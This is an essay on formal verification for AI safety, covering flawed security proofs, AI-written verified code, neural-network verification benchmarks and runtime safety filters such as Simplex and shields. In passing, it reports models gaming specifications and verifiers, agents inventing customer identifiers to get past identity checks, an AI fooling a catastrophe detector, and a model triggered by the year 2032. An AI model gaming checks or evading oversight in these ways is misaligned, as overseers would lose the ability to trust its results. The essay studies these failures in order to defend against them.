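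The same theorem assumes that nobody can measure time and that device interrupts are off. With interrupts off, a program must keep checking each device for new events, which Murray and van Oorschot call a severe restriction for many users. A system with interrupts turned back on may still isolate memory well, but the theorem as stated no longer covers it. Changes made for a proof can also cause harm. This proof required a new way of sharing processor time between programs, and the researchers who developed it acknowledged that it might let programs signal to each other through timing.

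Murray and van Oorschot give a similar example from WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections. Researchers added an extra message to the protocol so they could prove it secure by standard methods. The proof does not show whether the original version was insecure or merely inconvenient to analyse. If it was already secure, the modified version requires an extra message without giving users any more protection.

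These cases reflect a general limit: a security proof applies to a model of a machine, and the real machine may behave in ways the model omits. For example, a line of code might read item i of a list only if i is less than the list's length. Before January 2018, a careful engineer could have proved that this line affects only the parts of the cache, the processor's fast memory, that belong to the list and a few named variables. That month researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that exploits how modern processors predict what a program will do next. A processor may read beyond the end of the list before it has finished checking i, and although it discards the result, the read leaves a trace in the cache. Every step of the engineer's proof could be valid and the code still be open to attack, because the proof's model left out these early reads.

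The record supports a very small r in the earlier formula, q + n × r, because nobody in these studies found verified code that violated its proved property. But q was not small, since all five systems had at least one fault in a model, a specification, a tool or the surrounding code. Five out of five is not an estimate of the usual rate, because researchers chose these systems for their prominence, three were prototypes, and most of the faults were easy to fix. It does make a q of 1% look very optimistic for a first version. Engineers could correct these systems after someone found the faults, whereas the argument from long chains is about mistakes that nobody can correct afterwards.

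### "Provably secure" encryption

Cryptography has a longer history of proofs that people relied on too much. Muehlhauser collected several cases in the article on security proofs that MIRI published in 2013. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who can efficiently read messages in his encryption scheme can also efficiently find the prime factors of a large number. The proof therefore guarantees security only if factoring is hard, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

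Ron Rivest soon pointed out a second problem. The proof did not cover an attacker who can persuade the user to decrypt a message of the attacker's choice. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. Suppose n is 77. The attacker squares 10, which leaves a remainder of 23, and asks the user to decrypt 23. Four numbers below 77 have this remainder when squared: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The user's program cannot determine which one the attacker started with. If it returns 45, the attacker subtracts 10 and gets 35, which has the factor 7 in common with 77. The attacker now knows that the secret primes are 7 and 11 and can decrypt any message sent to the user. If the program returns 10 or 67, the attacker learns nothing and tries another number.

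In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA, another encryption system, by studying the error messages it returned after failed attacks. Other attackers measure the power a computer uses or the radiation it gives off while it decrypts. Security proofs usually leave out these kinds of attack.

Sometimes the proof is wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a proof of its security, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed how to break it. A four-page proof in the 2007 paper contained an error that nobody had noticed. Proof checkers are designed to catch this kind of error, so the case supports using formal proofs over ordinary ones. A proof checker would not have helped Rabin, however, because his theorem was correct.

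### The 2013 forecast

Muehlhauser objected in 2013 that verification does not scale, and the figures for seL4 supported his objection. Its team verified about 375 lines per person-year. At that rate, verifying a program of ten million lines would take more than 26,000 person-years. Murray and van Oorschot also observe that changing one line of code can invalidate large parts of the reasoning in an existing proof. A self-improving AI would change its code constantly. Fallenstein replied, in the interview with MIRI, that future AIs would be capable of the task.

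They have since become good at mathematical proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) cites Seed-Prover, a system that in August 2025 proved 78% of a collection of formalized past olympiad problems. A proof checker can confirm such proofs, but someone still has to make sure that each formal statement matches the original problem.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) cautions that success in mathematics may not carry over to software. Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested language models on software by giving them formal specifications and asking for both a program and a proof. In one task, the inputs are two numbers written as lists of binary digits, lowest digit first. The specification requires the output to contain only zeros and ones and to equal the sum of the inputs. For [1, 1] and [1], which stand for 3 and 1, [0, 0, 1] is correct because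 it stands for 4. The model can use any method of addition as long as it proves that the method always works.

Each model usually had five attempts and could use the error messages from one attempt in the next. Dafny, Lean or Verus (a verifier for Rust) checked the results. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model, GPT-5, succeeded on 31% in Verus and 18% in Lean. An automated solver fills in much of the proof in Dafny and Verus, whereas in Lean the model has to supply more of it. Using a solver is easier but relies on more software, and the tool faults in IronFleet were in programs built around Dafny.

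The verifier rejected the failed attempts, so a success rate as low as 18% would make an AI slow to improve itself but not unsafe. The rates are rising quickly. On an easier task, in which the model is given a program and only has to add what Dafny needs to verify it, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) attributes the 68% to Claude 3 Opus on a set of 782 programs.

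*WybeCoder* (2026) reports a gain from organising the work better. Its system combines an automated solver with proofs that a language model writes in Lean, and can run several copies of the model on separate parts of a problem. On Verina, a set of 189 small programming tasks, combining the two kinds of proof raised the success rate from 15% to 55% with a small amount of computing. Performance kept improving as the computing budget grew by several orders of magnitude. The success rate also counts cases in which the system proved that a task's claim was false.

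These programs are small, however. Most of the tasks in the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues ask for a single function, and *WybeCoder* presents Heapsort, a sorting method that takes a few dozen lines, as an example of a complex algorithm. One larger test, *Vero* (2026), has AI agents based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 attempt whole software repositories in Lean. An attempt succeeds only if the agent proves every specification, because one missing proof may mean that the code is wrong, and many of the specifications in a repository can be easy to prove.

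Fallenstein's forecast about finding proofs has held up much better than Muehlhauser's objection. But she also expected the AI to prove theorems about all of its own components, and none of these results covers a system nearly as large or varied. Some of those components would probably be neural networks, which need different methods of proof.

### Who writes the specification?

The other half of Muehlhauser's objection was about the hours people need to write a correct specification. Bursuc and colleagues skipped this step in their main test by supplying the specifications. Language models had translated many of these from another programming language or from an ordinary description. Some translations made the task trivial, for instance by replacing a demanding condition with one that is always true. The team used another language model to look for such changes and then inspected a random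 sample by hand. They still found a handful of specifications that a trivial program could satisfy. Some were bad translations, but others were flawed because people had left out part of what they wanted.

This is the same weakness as in Abs, where "always return 0" meets the specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a paper on AI-written verified code, is named after it. Careless programmers may write a weak specification by accident, but a language model under pressure to pass can also look for a way around a good one. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen answers for tricks they had seen models use and for known ways to bypass a verifier, such as Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof. *WybeCoder* reports another problem, which it calls specification leakage, and uses a language model to judge whether the programs were written as genuine step-by-step instructions.

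These flaws appeared in benchmark exercises, where they do no damage, and their number is a poor guide to how often AI-verified software will fail in use. Still, like the faults in the older systems, they came from the specification or the acceptance process, not from a proof step that a sound checker should have rejected.

Models have more difficulty when they have to write the specification themselves. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) gave seven open-weight models plain-language descriptions of 11 programming problems and asked for verified Dafny programs. Without further help, five of the models produced none. The best, Gemma 4-31B, solved six of the 11 problems when it had five attempts at each. The strongest commercial models would probably do better. But a higher score would not by itself show that the programs do what the descriptions ask, because Dafny checks only that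 a program agrees with its specification, and here the same model wrote both.

Specifications can be tested. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that deliberately damages a program and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing a requirement. For one function in IronFleet, the tool needed about 8,000 attempts on average to find a suitable change, which would be tedious for a person but is easy for a machine. They also combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request could move the counter to any value. This unwanted behavior showed that the specification lacked a rule about repeated requests.

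An AI could run such tests on a very large scale, which would reduce the labour that worried Muehlhauser, but someone still has to recognise when a result is wrong. This is quick for a counter but harder for harm, because people disagree about what counts as harm. A specification of harm could pass every test they think of and still omit something important.

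## Proofs about trained neural networks

The code that runs a neural network is short, and engineers could verify it much as they verified seL4. The code multiplies and adds numbers, applies a simple function to the results, and repeats this for each layer. But the network's behaviour also depends on its parameters, the numbers set by training, and there may be billions of them. A proof that the code multiplies correctly therefore doesn't show whether the network will recognise a pedestrian. A safety filter avoids this problem by checking only the network's actions, but Fallenstein expected an AI to prove things about its learned parts too. Researchers can prove such things about some networks, most of them small.

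### Bounds on a network's output

The usual theorem is that, for every input in some region, the output stays within certain bounds. For a network that labels photographs, the region might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 2 of the 255 brightness steps in each pixel. The bound might be that "stop sign" keeps the highest score.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how such a proof works. The inputs x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes

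h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
y = h1 − h2.

The function max(0, z), called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is never negative.

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which records only the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, and so does h1. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1. The lowest possible y is then 0 − 1 = −1. The bound y ≥ −1 is correct but useless here. It combines h1 = 0 with h2 = 1, which no input can produce together, because h1 = 0 requires x1 to be 0 and h2 = 1 requires x1 to be 1.

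A better method keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2, so

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = x1/2 + 3x2/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2.

This is closer, but the engineer still has to consider two cases. The other unit needs no split, because x1 + x2 is never negative. If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 = x1 − x2 and y = 2x2, which is at least 0. If x1 < x2, then h2 = 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is also at least 0. These cases cover every input, so y ≥ 0.

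### Why the cases multiply

Every unit whose sign is unsettled may need a split, and each split can double the number of cases, so n such units can produce up to 2^n cases. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10^90, far too many to check one at a time.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether some input in a region violates a property of this kind is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed violation quickly by running the network on it. But every known method for finding a violation, or showing that none exists, takes exponential time on the worst networks, and most computer scientists doubt that any method is fast on all networks.

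The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not C" becomes 1 − C. For a condition with parts q1, q2 and q3, the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)),

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. It then adds up the results. The total can equal the number of conditions only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly. (The full proof adds a few units to rule out inputs between 0 and 1.)

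This result concerns the worst case, so like Rice's theorem it doesn't rule out success on the programs people care about. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' tool, delays splitting a unit into cases until it seems unavoidable. After it had split about 10% of the units, the tightened bounds often settled the rest without further splits.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The networks in those experiments have been a standard test since. ACAS Xu is a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. It originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. That size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than three megabytes.

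Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, the angle between the two aircraft's headings, and their speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The system chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height.

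Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had failed, the 3/N rule would only put the failure rate below one in 500,000 for encounters like those simulated. Katz and colleagues instead tried to prove ten properties of the networks. The first is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the intruder is at least 17 kilometres away and flying at no more than 66 km/h, and the system's own aircraft is flying at 1,256 km/h or more. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on the other four. It also proved that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is straight ahead.

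It also found violations. One network disagreed with the original table for some inputs, a fault that had also turned up in simulations, and the plan was to retrain it. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is far away, failed for 35 networks. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, which means the specification was wrong.

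None of the ten properties is a guarantee that the aircraft will not collide. Proving that would require a world model of how both aircraft move after each piece of advice, and Katz and colleagues left that proof for later work.

### How large a network can tools verify?

An annual competition gives the best picture of the field. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the results from July 2026. In the main track, 13 tools attempted 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Like most of the leading tools, it combines straight-line bounds such as (z + 1)/2 with splitting, and runs on a graphics processor.

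The ACAS Xu problems are now easy. Some originally took days, but three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The table shows the winner's results on these and four other sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is right in a given region | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Predicted lifetime stays in range or changes in the right direction | 45 | 17 | 0 |
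| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | Label survives small changes | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Larger image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | Generated image shows a vehicle at the requested distance | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters. Some of its properties allow only one pixel to change, while others allow small changes to all 150,528 input values.

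Participants voted on which problem sets would count in the main track, and nearly a third of the problems concern networks with only about 4,000 parameters, so the 94% doesn't estimate how often verification would work on a randomly chosen network. In a set of 60 problems chosen to span a range of difficulty, all using image classifiers trained to be verifiable, the winner solved 38.

Training a network to be verifiable makes proofs easier but reduces accuracy. The competition report gives figures for classifiers that sort small photographs into ten categories. One, trained to withstand changes of 2 brightness steps out of 255, labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier can prove that the correct label withstands those changes for 66.0% of test images. A similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps labels 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

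Language models are much larger than any of these networks. Gemma 4-31B, the open-weight model that wrote some verified Dafny programs, has 31 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as VGGNet16. It is also a transformer, a type of network whose outputs are harder to bound because it multiplies quantities that depend on the input. The two networks in the competition's vision transformer set have at most 76,000 parameters each, so Gemma is about 400,000 times larger. The strongest commercial models are probably larger still, though their developers rarely publish parameter counts.

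Apart from size, another difficulty is deciding which region of inputs a proof about language should cover. One set of problems concerns chatbots that must recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human. A language model turns the user's sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies the list. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence and defined the region as the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that match no sentence, but it may not cover rewordings that the researchers didn't generate. It also does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

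### Can people trust the verifiers?

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Agate gave 955, which its developer attributed partly to a last-minute bug. The organisers can easily check a claimed counterexample by running the network. A false claim of proof is much harder to catch, because they usually discover it only if another tool finds a counterexample. One set of problems therefore contains counterexamples that its designers made hard to find.

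Rounding is another source of error. Many verification methods treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the result of each multiplication, so an output very close to a bound may fall on either side of it. As with Abs in Java, a theorem that is true of the mathematics may therefore be false of the program that runs. In 2026 the organisers had to create a separate category for counterexamples that were valid only within a small tolerance. Reluplex kept its rounding errors small but could not guarantee that its answers were correct.

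Most of these results are not formal proofs in the strict sense, because accepting them requires trusting the whole verification tool. Researchers have built tools that produce a proof that a separate program can check, and Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require such a proof.

This would matter even more if AI wrote the verifiers. Two researchers had Claude Code write Vibecheck, the tool that came second, over two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. It solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. Its success fits Fallenstein's expectation that AI would take over the laborious parts of verification. But an AI that writes the verifier for its own successor is an untrusted suggester, and a clean record on 3,373 problems doesn't prove that the verifier is correct.

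### Proofs based on how a network works

Verification tools treat a network as one large formula. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which algorithm the network has learned, and that knowledge can make a proof much shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on 151 one-layer transformers, each trained from a different random start to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

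There are only 64^4 possible inputs, or about 17 million, so running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. The average accuracy was 99.92%, and the calculation took about 140 trillion (2^47) arithmetic operations per network. This would soon become impossible with a longer list of numbers.

Gross and colleagues then worked out how the networks worked. A transformer gives each item in its input a weight, called attention, that determines how much the item affects the output. These networks gave larger numbers more attention, multiplying it by about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copied the number with the most. The order of the numbers hardly mattered. The researchers used part of this explanation to show that they only needed to check inputs containing at most three different numbers, because correct answers on those guarantee correct answers on the related inputs with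 four. The resulting proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3% and needed about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer.

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. One that took about 2^21 operations guaranteed 70% accuracy, but only 35% without a particular technique for combining bounds. A few variants guaranteed almost nothing, although the networks were just as accurate as before.

Gross and colleagues call the cause compounding structureless errors. A short proof replaces parts of the network with simple approximations and must then allow for the small errors this introduces. Suppose there are 10,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is usually around 1. But unless someone can prove that they cancel, the proof has to allow for a total of 100. When the researchers approximated four matrices separately, the bound on the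 combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. The errors can also build up more in a network with many layers.

Each proof consists of a general argument, which holds for any parameters in a network of the same design, and a calculation on the particular parameters. Only the calculation has to be repeated after retraining, which is an advantage for a system that keeps changing. If the new network has learned a different algorithm, the guarantee gets weaker but remains true, and an AI could use the drop as a warning. However, even a perfect proof of this kind would be far from enough for Fallenstein's purposes, because these networks get about eight inputs in 10,000 wrong and a bound on average accuracy does not identify which ones.

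*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) for developing the method further. It presents compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, since an explanation that closely matches the network should give a tight bound from a short proof. This test is scientifically useful even if the bounds never become strong enough for safety.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a related approach to networks that other people had already trained. The largest is GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. A transformer turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, and the paper provides certificates that small changes to those numbers will not change the word GPT-2 predicts next. With a safety margin of 1.5, some certificates were wrong. Raising the margin to 2 removed the known errors in 450 test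 cases, but the main success rate fell from 54% to 40%. The evidence that 2 is large enough comes from those cases, so the guarantee still depends partly on testing.

### Estimates without proof

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might analyze the typical case instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center funded their project and has been developing methods of this kind, which it calls heuristic arguments. Its *Research update* describes a heuristic estimator as a fast program that takes arguments about some quantity and returns a best guess at its value.

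One of its examples is SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. Nobody knows whether any 256-bit input produces an output of all zeros, because there are too many inputs to try and no one has found a proof either way. But if each output bit behaves like a fair coin flip, a given input produces all zeros with probability 2^−256. There are 2^256 inputs, so the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. Anyone who found a relevant pattern in the function would have to revise this figure.

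The small network from the start of this section shows how the same thinking applies to parameters. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The average of h1 is 1. The difference x1 − x2 has an average of 0 and a variance of 1/6. If it followed a bell curve, the average of max(0, x1 − x2) would be √(1/6)/√(2π), or about 0.163. Subtracting this from 1 gives an estimate of 0.837 for the average of y. The exact value is 5/6, or about 0.833. The estimate took one line of arithmetic and no runs of the network, whereas random sampling would need about 15,000 runs to get a typical error this small.

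The same shortcut is inaccurate for rare events. The exact standard deviation of y is about 0.47. If y also followed a bell curve, it would be negative about 4% of the time, but the proof by cases showed that it never is. This error is a false alarm, but in another network the same assumption could lead us to miss a real danger.

The center is most concerned with rare events. Its *Competing with sampling* considers a plan in which developers build a catastrophe detector and train the AI to keep the detector's expected score low. The post points out that an AI smarter than the detector could fool it, and that estimating a very low risk from random samples is extremely slow, for the same reasons that testing is inadequate for long chains. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Samples of today's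 inputs would never reveal this, but the trigger must be somewhere in the parameters. His team's experiments on estimating rare outputs used language models with one to four layers.

The Alignment Research Center reorganised its research in 2025 around the goal of beating random sampling, according to *ARC progress update*. It has since done so in one setting. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* covers multilayer perceptrons, plain networks like the example above, with random parameters and inputs drawn from a bell curve. For wide networks, its method estimates the average output more accurately than sampling does, both in theory and in experiments, without running the network.

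But these networks have not been trained. Training adds structure to the parameters, and an estimator that treats structured quantities as random may be badly wrong. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists what is still missing, including tools that identify this structure as training adds it and a way to handle realistic inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT. Estimating the average output of a random network is also a different problem from estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe.

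Heuristic arguments loosely fit the phrase "something that looks very much like" logic in Fallenstein's forecast, but they cannot yet do the job she wanted proof to do. They resemble logic in that they work step by step from a description of the system, and a critic can dispute each step. But a newly discovered pattern in the parameters can overturn a heuristic estimate, though not a valid proof. A checker could confirm that the estimator followed its rules, but this would not show that the answer is close to the truth. In the formula q + n × r, every new network would bring its own estimation error, so r would not disappear.

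However, she wanted near-certainty mainly for the code that checks whether rewrites keep the same goals. If that code can be ordinary software, or a network about as small as those in ACAS Xu, existing methods could prove some of its properties. But if recognising good goals takes a network the size of a language model, current methods are far from proving such properties, and a successful heuristic estimator might provide the best evidence available.

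## Verified safety filters around learned systems

A safety filter checks only a learned system's actions, so it can be a short program that engineers verify with existing methods, however large the learned system is. Control engineers use the same idea to guard against errors by complicated software and human pilots.

### The Simplex design

The standard verified safety filter in control engineering is Simplex. It combines an advanced controller, which runs the machine well but is unverified, with a simple backup controller that does little except keep the machine safe. A decision module passes on the advanced controller's commands while they are safe and otherwise switches to the backup. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that engineers certify the backup and the decision module in advance, but not the advanced controller.

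The difficulty is knowing when to switch. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The decision module therefore has to keep the machine in what *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls recoverable states, from which the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. A car moving at speed v towards a wall at distance d, with brakes that slow it at rate b, is in a recoverable state if

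v² ≤ 2bd.

Suppose the car is 10 metres from the wall and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The highest recoverable speed is then 10 metres per second. If the car is moving at exactly that speed and follows the advanced controller's command to hold it for another tenth of a second, it will be 9 metres from the wall, where the highest recoverable speed is only about 9.5 metres per second. The decision module therefore brakes instead. A tenth of a second later the car is 9.025 metres away and moving at 9.5 metres per second, which is still just recoverable.

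The general proof is equally short. The machine starts in a recoverable state. The decision module allows an action only if the next state is recoverable too. Otherwise the backup acts, and by definition it takes the machine from one recoverable state to another. The machine therefore never leaves the recoverable states.

This proof does not depend on how the advanced controller chooses its commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) points out that the proof does not get harder as that controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes. An AI could therefore rewrite its advanced controller a billion times, and for this one property the extra risk per rewrite, r in the earlier formula, would be zero, provided that no rewrite can alter the filter. The advanced controller also doesn't have to attach a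 proof to each action, unlike the suggester in Fallenstein and Soares's design.

For complicated machines, it may be impossible to work out all the recoverable states beforehand. The decision module can instead simulate the backup before each action and check that it reaches somewhere safe, such as a parked position for a car or a holding circle for an aircraft. Even the backup can be unverified, because if it fails to find a new safe path, the machine follows the last one that passed the check. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that such a design is safe and applied it to simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks. The networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide.

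The trusted base includes the operating system and sensors as well as the filter. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating system fault can crash the backup or the decision module, removing the protection. A verified kernel such as seL4 would reduce this risk, but it would not help if a sensor reported the wrong distance to a wall.

### A filter for a water tank

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers usually call a safety filter for such a system a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield by treating safety as a game between the system and its environment. After each action, the environment may respond in any way that a simple model of it permits. An action is safe only if the system can still avoid every forbidden state, however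 the environment responds.

For example, the water in a small tank must stay at levels 1 to 4, because the tank is empty at 0 and overflows at 5. At each step, a learned controller opens or closes a valve. Opening it raises the level by 1 or 2, and closing it lowers the level by 0 or 1, but the exact change is unpredictable.

| Level | If the valve opens | If the valve closes | What the filter does |
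|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | Forces "open" |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | Allows either |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | 2 or 3 | Forces "close" |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | 3 or 4 | Forces "close" |

The filter allows at least one action at every level, and every action it allows leads to a level from 1 to 4. The tank will therefore never run dry or overflow, whatever action the controller outputs. As with Abs, the logical reasoning was done beforehand, and the filter only looks up a row in the table while the tank is in use.

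Now suppose that opening the valve sometimes raises the level by 3, but the filter's model doesn't include this larger rise. The filter still allows "open" at level 2, so the water can reach 5 and overflow. If each opening has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the larger rise, the chance of at least one overflow in a thousand openings at level 2 is about 63%.

Engineers who know about the larger rise can compute a new filter that also forces "close" at level 2, and the tank is safe again. But if opening the valve could raise the level by 4, no filter would work. At level 1, opening might cause an overflow and closing might empty the tank. Level 2 would then be unsafe, because opening might cause an overflow and closing might lead to level 1. The same reasoning rules out levels 3 and 4, so the engineers would need a different valve.

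The tank in the paper by Alshiekh and colleagues holds 100 litres, and its valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Water can enter at 2 litres per second, so opening the valve may add 6 litres before the controller can close it again. The shield therefore prevents the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game used to compute the shield has 602 states, and the computation took less than a second.

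A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions, or it can replace the learner's choice when that choice is unsafe. If the learner receives the ordinary reward after a replacement, it never has to learn that its own choice was unsafe. Penalising unsafe choices discourages them, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee the learner will stop making them. The learned controller may therefore be dangerous without the shield, which must stay on after training.

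### Trials with and without a filter

Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded learners on four kinds of task. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured areas in order without hitting walls or another moving robot, and in one of them it also could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps. Only the unshielded robots ended up with negative rewards. A simulated car without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while a shielded one learned faster and never crashed. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface, and the shielded learner did as well as the unshielded one. In a water tank task, both learners eventually found an optimal policy, but the shielded one needed much less time.

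The shields therefore did not reduce reward overall, and they often helped because the learner wasted fewer attempts on disasters. An experiment in one of the grid worlds also tested an alternative to the shield, training an unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions, but that robot never reached the highest reward. In the larger grid world, only the shielded version that let the robot rank three actions and did not penalise it for unsafe ones found the best path.

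The conditions of these trials favoured shields. The grid-world models were exact, so those trials did not test what happens when a model is wrong. In Seaquest, the learner received only the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. On a real machine, the filter would depend on sensors, and perhaps on another neural network to interpret them. Researchers are working on shields that need less exact knowledge. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that learns the model, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) addresses guarantees about probabilities. A learned model can also be wrong, so part of the assurance would then have to come from data.

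Results are more mixed for language-model agents, which act by calling tools such as a program that changes an airline booking. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah and Sah (2026) tested two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. They compared ordinary agents with agents that planned first and with agents whose actions had to pass a policy check. They counted tasks completed safely separately from tasks completed by breaking a rule. In many of the unsafe successes, the agent invented a customer's identifier to get past a required identity check. Enforcing the policy made conversations longer and used more computing power, but did not ensure that agents finished their tasks safely.

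*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that even when enforcement stopped up to 94% of individual unsafe actions, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Missed actions also add up over a long task. If an agent attempts 20 unsafe actions and the filter has an independent 94% chance of stopping each one, it will stop all of them only 29% of the time. The tank filter stops every unsafe action because its table covers every level and both valve positions.

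Blocking an action can also leave a task half finished. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's flight and then tries to book a replacement that the airline's rules forbid. A filter that blocks the booking enforces the rule but leaves the customer without a flight. In Simplex terms, the agent left the recoverable states when it cancelled the original flight, and a filter that judges one action at a time would have allowed the cancellation because it broke no rule.

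*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. The filter enforces the rules while the agent works, and the agent can use the verified plan to continue when the filter blocks an action. The paper reports 1.7 times the average task success of the best alternatives and no violations of the written policies. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison with the survey's figures, but the results suggest that part of the performance loss comes from how designers handle a blocked action.

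A safety filter can also help a system complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes agents that silently put a database into a wrong state from which they could no longer complete the task. A fixed check before each tool call stopped some of these actions, which improved safety and task success. The paper does not claim that this happens in general, and a check may be worth having even if it makes an agent less successful.

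Fixed checks also stay in force when an agent loses its prompt instructions from its working text, as can happen during a long task. In the experiments in *Ghost in the Context* (2026), agents could still propose unsafe actions, but the guards blocked every violation that the policy language could express. This protection covers only rules that can be written in that language.

### Aircraft that pull up by themselves

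The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a Simplex filter whose advanced controller is a human pilot. It predicts the path the aircraft would take in an emergency recovery and compares it with a terrain map. According to Air Force Reserve Command, when the predicted path touches the ground, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until it is clear. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

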